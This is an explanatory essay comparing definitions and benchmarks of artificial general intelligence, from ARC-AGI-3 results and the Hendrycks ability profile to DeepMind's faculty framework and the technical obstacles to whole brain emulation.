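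"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from performance. A person may use AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work while the person gives guidance, or an agent that works alone. Better performance makes the more autonomous roles possible, but people don't have to use them. A hospital might use a system with Expert-level performance only as a consultant because a mistake could kill someone.

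The charter combines performance and autonomy by requiring systems to be "highly autonomous". Taken literally, this would let a company keep a system from counting as AGI by making employees approve every step, even though the system's abilities would be unchanged. Keeping the scales separate avoids this problem and makes it easier to distinguish how much of a risk comes from what a system can do and how much from what people allow it to do. However, Morris and colleagues didn't provide tests for placing a system on their performance scale. Creating those tests would still require choosing the tasks and deciding what "most" means.

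### Chollet's measure of learning

A developer can raise a system's performance on almost any fixed task by building in more knowledge or giving it more practice. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is therefore a poor measure of intelligence. If one system reaches a given strength at chess after 100 games and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled but differ greatly in how well they learn.

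Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula divides the amount of generalisation a task requires of a system by the system's built-in knowledge plus its experience, then averages the result over a chosen range of tasks. The full version relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly.

Legg and Hutter disagree substantially, because they don't think efficient use of computing resources belongs in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, people wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They would even count an impossibly large table of answers worked out in advance as intelligent, provided it got high rewards in enough environments. The table would do badly on Chollet's measure, since nearly all its knowledge would be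 built in. The two approaches are closer on experience, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward while learning and so scores lower on universal intelligence too.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test his idea. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic notions that most people share, such as objects, symmetry and counting. A typical one takes a person about 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take about five minutes.

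The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. It searched by brute force through programs assembled from hand-written parts, a practical method related to Levin search. Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

This success made the results harder to interpret. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colour code in one run, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the correct solutions, greatly reducing its need to adapt to new ones. Under Chollet's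 definition, this practice should count against the model, but a score based only on correct answers would not reflect it.

### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the foundation deliberately made them different from the public ones.

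The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI gets (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An AI that finished only the first level, in twice the baseline number of actions, would score less than 2% for the game.

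A model with a low score may therefore still have achieved something. For the human comparison, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. "Humans can solve 100%" means that some people solved each game, though most people may have failed some of them.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, 0.50%, according to revised results that the ARC Prize Foundation published in April. In September, ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the new model's scores as 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. An EconoTimes article on Astra (2026) still gave the same figures in late October.

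The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condensed long histories so that it could keep using earlier work. The headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

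| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score a lot. It also lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model often wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them.

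### What counts as the system

The same model got both scores, so "Astra's score" doesn't fully describe either. OpenAI had raised this issue before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past that game's first level.

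A person playing these games would remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, and no examiner would consider this outside help. That is a good reason to count the adapter as part of the system. Its memory functions help with many kinds of long task and contain no hints about the games.

Some other harnesses contain much more human insight. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games and then tested them on others. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The people who wrote that harness had evidently supplied strategies that suited only some games, so part of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to them.

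ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents with self-reported scores of 99% to 100% on the public games, some achieved for a few hundred dollars. These scores show little about general ability, since the public games are easier and anyone can study them in advance. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

The foundation originally said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, because a future AGI wouldn't need task-specific help. It also predicted that good ideas from external harnesses would end up inside companies' products, where testers can't see them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now accepts results from both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. This is a good reason to compare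 companies' models by their Standard scores, but it doesn't count against the claim that Astra with its adapter learned the games, because the two were tested together.

That claim still falls well short of the foundation's own definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. The score doesn't penalise calculations that don't change the game, although the 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The score also doesn't directly account for how much Astra practised on similar puzzles in training, which people outside OpenAI can't easily check. Because the games are private, Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions, but it may still have had practice of a more general kind.

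At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize's results support the narrower claim that a model with good memory software can learn small unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people. They don't show whether Astra meets the standard in OpenAI's charter. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

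### Adapting like a scientist

In 2025, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett described intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and an AGI as an artificial scientist, meaning a system that can adapt at least as generally as a human scientist.

Scientists often have to work without the feedback that most tests provide. They decide which question is worth asking, invent possible answers, and design an experiment to choose between them. Players of ARC-AGI-3 do a little of this, since they have to explore and work out the goal themselves, but each game has a solution and signals when a level is complete. A research question may have no solution, and nobody may know for years whether an answer was right. METR's staff considered none of the models' proposed evaluations useful (section 2), which is more direct evidence about whether models meet Bennett's standard than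 any game score.

The standard is also narrower than the charter's in one respect. A system could be an excellent scientist without outperforming people at most paid work, because much paid work requires physical skill or serves customers who want to deal with a person.

### The proposal to drop generality

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in late 2025 that general intelligence doesn't exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. He and his colleagues developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which proposes replacing AGI as the field's goal.

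Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for, and that this is not generality. Their first example is chess, in which the former world champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him easily. People find walking easy because their ancestors' survival depended on it, and they can't navigate by echoes as bats do.

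They then require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find fault with all the familiar ones. They consider Legg and Hutter's infeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. Definitions based on people or paid work are, in their view, inconsistent, because they use the word "general" for a limited set of tasks. They criticise the charter for covering only economically valuable work and because a test would need an endless list of tasks.

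Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems outperform general ones. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method is best for every problem. Training one model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, and DeepMind's AlphaFold made its major advance by concentrating on the structure of proteins. They would therefore rather have separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

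Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Their proposed measure of SAI is how quickly it acquires new skills.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already replied to LeCun in posts quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

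Universality in principle is a weak standard, since Levin search meets it for problems with checkable answers. Hassabis's better point is that people invented chess, science and airliners using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of the kind of transfer that "general" usually refers to. People can show such transfer without being good at every possible problem, or better at chess than a machine.

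The mathematical argument has a similar weakness. The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including ones with no pattern that anyone could learn. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives more weight to simple environments. The theorem is even less relevant to definitions that cover only human tasks, which share a lot of structure. Whether a general model or a specialist does better on such tasks is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between predicting protein structures and doing office work. A general system could also use AlphaFold when it needed a protein structure, as people do.

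SAI itself has to be very broad. A system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would satisfy most learning-based definitions of AGI, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's apart from the name and the human benchmark. They don't specify what makes a task useful, so they still have to solve the charter's problem of deciding which tasks count. They also measure only how fast a system learns, whereas Chollet accounts for prior training as well. A model that has already trained on thousands of similar games will pick up a new one quickly, even if it is no better at learning than other models.

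Their proposal is more persuasive as advice about research. It would be odd to stop at matching people if a machine could learn to do something more useful that no person can do, and a laboratory doesn't need to put every skill into one model. Both points would hold even if everyone kept the term AGI.

### No condition on origin

None of these definitions excludes a system because of how it came about. For Legg and Hutter, the agent can be any rule for choosing actions, and one of their examples is a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. A brain emulation's score would depend only on its behaviour. Morris and colleagues explicitly define AGI by capabilities rather than the processes behind them. An emulated accountant who learned new work as well as the original would count towards SAI or the charter's standard, just as trained software would.

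A network could also qualify as AGI. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so it is unclear whether one system must do most of the work or many could share it. If many could share it, thousands of specialized systems could together count as AGI, even if each did only one job. Legg and Hutter's formula would treat a network as a single agent if it received one stream of observations and returned one stream of actions.

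ARC Prize comes closest to a restriction, because it tries to exclude systems prepared specially for its games, but it doesn't restrict their origin. An emulation of an ordinary person who had never seen the games would meet the condition as well as the volunteers at the foundation's test centre in San Francisco did. A network of AI agents could also meet it, since the foundation tests whatever system responds through a company's interface and can't see how many models are behind it.

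## AGI as matching human cognition

Anyone testing for general intelligence can also take the list of abilities from psychology. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to measure them. On this approach, an AGI is a machine that has these abilities to at least the degree that people do.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility is the range of an AI's abilities, and proficiency is how good it is at each.

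### A map of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. People who do well on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, and scores on some tests are especially closely related. Someone who is good at repeating a list of digits is usually good at repeating a list of words, but may be only slightly better than average at rotating a shape in their head. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together across many people, and psychologists treat each group as the sign of an ability.

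*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the version by Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. In this version, the bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, and the middle level contains 16 broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top level is a single general factor, called g, which represents what all the tests have in common.

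Hendrycks and colleagues score ten broad abilities. They split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which McGrew's list combines, and they count reaction time as part of speed. They leave out smell, touch, movement and specialist knowledge because they want to measure an educated adult's mind rather than their senses, muscles or professional training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases its measure of generality on the same theory, but uses only five broad domains and includes a score for sensory and motor ability. The theory describes how people's abilities group together, but it doesn't determine which of them an AGI needs.

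### Turning tests for people into tests for machines

The definition comes with task descriptions and examples that anyone can use to grade a system by hand. To test working memory, an examiner might ask for a few nonsense words in alphabetical order. In one question about other people's beliefs, a shopper picks up a can with mouldy crisps inside, and the system has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must infer the sorting rule from being told only whether each choice was right. Tests of long-term storage check whether the system remembers something from earlier, such as an address that the user mentioned that day.

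Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept a high score on one set of questions as enough, since a developer may have trained the system on them. They advise examiners to rephrase questions or use similar ones. This makes the definition harder to game and allows examiners to use better tests as they appear, but two examiners may give the same system different scores. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it shows its abilities only when prompted.

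Each broad ability is worth 10% of the total score, divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4%, deduction and understanding other minds 2% each, and planning and adaptation 1% each. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Nowhere |
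| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Inventing facts |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | All of visual reasoning, and parts of the rest |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, quality of voice |
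| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

These models score zero on storage because training fixes their internal numbers, and later conversations don't change them. Users get around this by putting long documents or whole codebases into the text that the model reads before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which the model uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They say it takes a lot of computation and expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

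Some of the other losses seem to come from poor vision. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, another of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a verbal description instead of the picture. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models reason well enough but see badly. If so, poor vision lowers a model's scores in reasoning, working memory and speed as well as in visual processing, and vision has more influence on the total than its nominal 10%.

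Hendrycks and colleagues use 100% to mean a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a degree, so 57% doesn't mean a little over half of what a graduate can do. The sample questions cover calculus, Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and there are points for keeping a musical beat. Many graduates would lose marks, but the results table has no scores for people, so it doesn't show how many.

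### Models released in 2026

In August 2026, the official web page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other tests give a rough idea of how newer models might do. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from feedback (section 3), so it would probably gain some of the points for induction and adaptation that GPT-5 missed. It may also be faster at visual work. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, while its predecessor took 75.

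Storage is more doubtful. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester class Astra as an early form of competent AGI, but acknowledge that the learning they observed was limited to a single session. Hendrycks and colleagues test for recall in later sessions, so a system with that limit would earn few points for storage, however well it learned within a session. The article also reports that the AGI Society considers the published evidence insufficient to call Astra an AGI. The society found no comparable tests of the model for some abilities, so whether Astra has them is unknown.

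### The average or the weakest ability

Two systems with the same total score can be very different to work with. Suppose both total 60%. One scores 60% on every ability. The other gets full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and speed, but only 20% for vision, hearing and the three kinds of memory. The uneven system would beat nearly everyone in a written exam, but it would forget most of what people told it the day before. The even system would make mistakes in everything, but it could follow a project from one week to the next.

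Real models also differ in this way. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 current models on teamwork, rather than on the ten abilities, and found that models with similar overall scores could have very different strengths. A single total does not show such differences in either kind of test.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

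M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each as a percentage of the points available. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weak abilities more influence, until only the weakest counts. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

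| Way of combining the scores | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60% | 45% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60% | 33% |
| Weakest ability only | 60% | 20% |

Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% on it and GPT-5 scores 24%. He points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. This is weak support for the measure, because those puzzles mainly test reasoning and there is no particular reason to expect a measure of breadth to match them.

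The measure is also extremely sensitive to zeros. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storage instead of 0%, a difference no user would notice, its geometric mean would have been about 39%.

The choice between these averages does not affect whether a system is an AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a total of 100% requires full marks for every ability. It does matter for measuring progress or applying a lower threshold. Writing with Hiscott, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident. A model could score just above 95% while missing almost half the points for storage.

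Judging a system only by its weakest ability would be too strict. A person blind from birth would score close to zero for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Being unable to retain new information is more serious, because almost every long project requires it, while poor musical judgement affects little else. Whether a weakness in one ability disqualifies a system therefore depends on how much its other abilities rely on that one, which neither the average nor the minimum score reflects. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

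### DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind use only profiles and give no total. They also list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but their list is not the same:

- Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a tempting response.
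- The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks.

Burnell and colleagues don't treat mathematics, reading and writing as separate faculties, so school subjects are less prominent than in the Hendrycks definition. Learning, attention and self-monitoring are more prominent, as is dealing with other people, which Hendrycks and colleagues spread over several abilities. Burnell and colleagues count motor control as a faculty but not speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately for every faculty.

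Their main improvement is the comparison with a sample of adults (section 1), which they would make separately for each faculty. They think a system that falls below the median on one or more faculties is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system that beats the median on all ten would probably do well in many.

Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People's abilities tend to go together, which makes it more common. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven. A machine that met this standard would be more well-rounded than most of the people in the sample.

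Burnell and colleagues also treat tools differently. They would test a whole system with its built-in tools, because users get the whole system and outsiders often can't separate the parts. But a tool can replace the ability under test. A model that looks up historical dates online shows that it can search, not that it remembers history. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard the search as another contortion, since finding public facts is no substitute for remembering private conversations and past work. Testing the whole system is the right way to predict how useful a product will be, but tests without the tool are more informative for finding out why it fails.

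So far this is only a plan. The published profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, they announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to create the missing tests.

### Matching the mind without copying the brain

The AI researcher Pei Wang lists five ways a machine could resemble a human mind: in structure, behaviour, capability, function and principle. Remembering a telephone number shows how they differ.

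- **Structure:** the machine contains a model of the parts of the brain that store memories.
- **Behaviour:** it remembers and forgets as a person would, and mixes up the same digits.
- **Capability:** it gives the right number when someone asks for it.
- **Function:** it has a process that stores new information and another that finds it again, whatever they consist of.
- **Principle:** it follows the same general rule as the mind, such as keeping what it is most likely to need when it can't keep everything.

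An ordinary phone has the capability but not the structure or the behaviour. A crude model of brain tissue might have some of the structure but remember nothing.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to know whether a system has the abilities that underlie human thought, and they use what it can do as evidence. Burnell and colleagues explicitly consider what a system accomplishes and not how, so that their framework doesn't favour any method of building AI. Under either approach, a trained neural network could qualify even if nothing inside it resembled a brain. Copying a brain's structure (section 5) might be one way to get the same abilities, but neither definition requires it.

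Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, give a possible reason for leaving human-like processes out of the definition. Whether a machine needs them to achieve human-like results is an empirical question, and a definition shouldn't settle it in advance.

Tests designed for people may not measure the same function in a machine. A person repeating a long list of digits backwards has to hold it in mind, so the test measures working memory. A one-line program can reverse a list of any length, but this doesn't show whether it could keep track of an argument. Burnell and colleagues recommend several differently structured tasks for each faculty, which makes such shortcuts less likely to work on all of them.

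### Objections to the human standard

*The Relativity of AGI* rejects "human-level" as a definition because it doesn't specify a population, a set of tasks or a resource limit (section 1 covers population). The paper instead makes every claim about AGI depend on four things: which tasks are allowed, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use, including computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.

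The Hendrycks definition does fairly well on this list's criteria for tasks and weights, but badly on resources. A system that spends a thousand dollars on an answer gets the same points as one that spends a cent, except perhaps in the 10% of the score given for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues could fix this by stating a budget, and still compare systems with people.

The paper also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. How serious this is depends on what "small" means. If an examiner replaces 1% of the tasks, a system's average score can fall by at most one percentage point, so only a borderline case would lose its status. But if the examiner alters every task slightly, the score could collapse. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse. People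 would hardly notice the change. This is a good reason to test variations of each task, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a different problem. Calling behaviour intelligent both describes and praises it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide what is worth praising. They review criticisms of human intelligence tests, including that teachers' expectations and stereotypes affect some groups' scores, and that standardised tests ignore how disabled people manage in ordinary social settings. They regard excluding physical work from a definition of AGI as another value judgement, since physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones.

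The Hendrycks definition contains many such judgements. Its examples are in English, and the five branches of mathematics together have as much weight as everything to do with hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. The results are still meaningful, because whether GPT-5 can rotate a shape doesn't depend on anyone's values. But two groups with different priorities could give that ability different weights, and so rank the same systems differently without either making a mistake.

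The most serious objection is that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers treat good results on collections of benchmarks as evidence of "general" intelligence, largely without reference to psychologists' work on people. In that work, g is a pattern in the scores of many people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even in people, factor analysis can't show that a single cause produces the pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems' abilities also correlated, either with one another or with the amount of computing used to train them. These correlations could just mean that companies with more computing power improve many abilities at once.

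An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because someone with the tested abilities usually has others too. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Testing every ability separately, as both frameworks propose, would reveal gaps like this, but not the lack of an ability that nobody thought to test because every healthy person has it. A machine might score 100% and still lack such an ability, so success in long, varied work would be a useful additional check. Burnell and colleagues likewise warn that tests of cognition can't replace tests of a system in the job it will do.

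### The only agreed example

The usual defence of the human standard is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. LeCun disagrees because he thinks human intelligence is too specialised to call general (section 3). But people who use the term "AGI" nearly always have human abilities in mind, and no other known system has learned to do so many different things.

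The single example of humans can show that a set of abilities is sufficient for general intelligence, but not that each one is necessary. People have small working memories and learn from little data, and it is hard to tell which of these facts matters for being general and which reflects how human brains evolved. A machine with an enormous working memory might manage with a kind of long-term storage that would severely impair a person. Burnell and colleagues expect AI to develop abilities that don't fit their list, and note that some systems can already perceive their surroundings by laser.

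The human standard is therefore more useful for recognising AGI than for ruling it out. If a machine matched people on all ten abilities and on long projects, it would be hard to deny that it was general. If it failed on one ability, it would not match human cognition, but an examiner would still have to check whether it could do the same work by other means.

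## Brain emulation as a form of AGI

Whole brain emulation (section 1) aims to copy a particular person's brain, which would be the most direct way to match human cognition. An emulated person is a useful test case for definitions of AGI because it would have a full set of human abilities that no engineer designed.

### Copying causes as well as behaviour

After a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the field. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose a brain is in state x(t) at time t and receives inputs I(t) from the senses. Its next state and its current output are

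x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule by which the brain's state changes from moment to moment, and g turns that state into outputs such as movements. Another system simulates the brain if it gives roughly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its states also change according to f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would remember the event as the writer does, or say that it had no memory of it.

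Researchers might be able to emulate intelligence without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that it could be reproduced from a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which the parts affect one another. Researchers would still need some understanding, if only to know which data to collect.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

Technicians start by chemically preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photographing every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so most participants in the Oxford workshop thought the images would have to show details as small as 5 nanometres. Damage to a slice can interrupt the tracing of every fibre that ran through it. The amount of data is also a problem, because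 at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction, images of a mouse brain would fill about a million terabytes, and those of a human brain more than two billion.

Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. People have to correct the software's mistakes, such as joining two neurons or cutting one in half. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion.

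The model also needs the properties of each cell and synapse, but electron microscopes show shapes much better than molecules. A newer method, expansion microscopy, makes the tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. It also preserves labels that identify particular proteins, which helps researchers work out how a synapse behaves.

Programmers have to decide how much detail the model includes. A simple model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. A more realistic one has many compartments, each with its own voltage and its own channels that let charged particles through. Still finer models would include individual proteins or even atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level, the details stop mattering to the larger pattern, a property they call scale separation. Computers have this property, since a program runs the same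 way whatever the individual electrons do, but turbulent water does not. They accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too. Most workshop participants expected a suitable level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and models that track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

For simpler neuron models, memory is now a bigger obstacle than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one advanced graphics chip could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain fast enough. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has less than 0.3 terabytes.

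A human emulation would also need an environment and either a simulated body or a robot, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. The brain responds to hormones and other chemicals from the rest of the body, and the spinal cord stores some learned control of movement. Sandberg and Bostrom think a person whose emulated brain was attached to a generic spinal cord might need months of subjective time to adapt and would be essentially paralysed until then.

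Finally, researchers have to compare the emulation with the original. They can't expect the two to behave identically, because even three connected neurons can be chaotic, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the outcomes diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the emulation behaves in a way the original might have.

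They also distinguish several degrees of success. A model might produce only general brain activity, such as sleep and waking. A better one would show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. An emulation of an individual would have to resemble that individual's brain more closely than any other. One test is to train an animal before scanning its brain and check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

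### Why the wiring is not enough

Circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently, depending on how strong the connections are and whether they excite or inhibit. In a very crude model of two neurons that excite each other, each neuron's activity at the next step is the other's current activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. If both start at 1 and the strength is 0.9, their activity falls to about 0.12 after 20 steps. If the strength is 1.1, it rises to almost 7. If one neuron inhibits the other instead of exciting it, activity swings above and below its resting level.

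Electron microscope images give some clues to a synapse's strength, such as the synapse's size, but little direct information about its chemistry. Some signals don't use synapses. In one set of experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in living *C. elegans* worms and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. *C. elegans* has more than 300 signalling chemicals of one such type, the neuropeptides, about as many as it has neurons, and no model of the worm includes them yet.

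Biologists published the first wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but almost 40 years later nobody could use it to reproduce everything the worm does.

Recording activity before death would supply some of the missing information. But even in worms, researchers usually record only about half the neurons at once, and several sets of connection strengths could often explain the activity they observe. Researchers can narrow these down by stimulating particular neurons and observing what changes. They can't simply combine data from different animals, because as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

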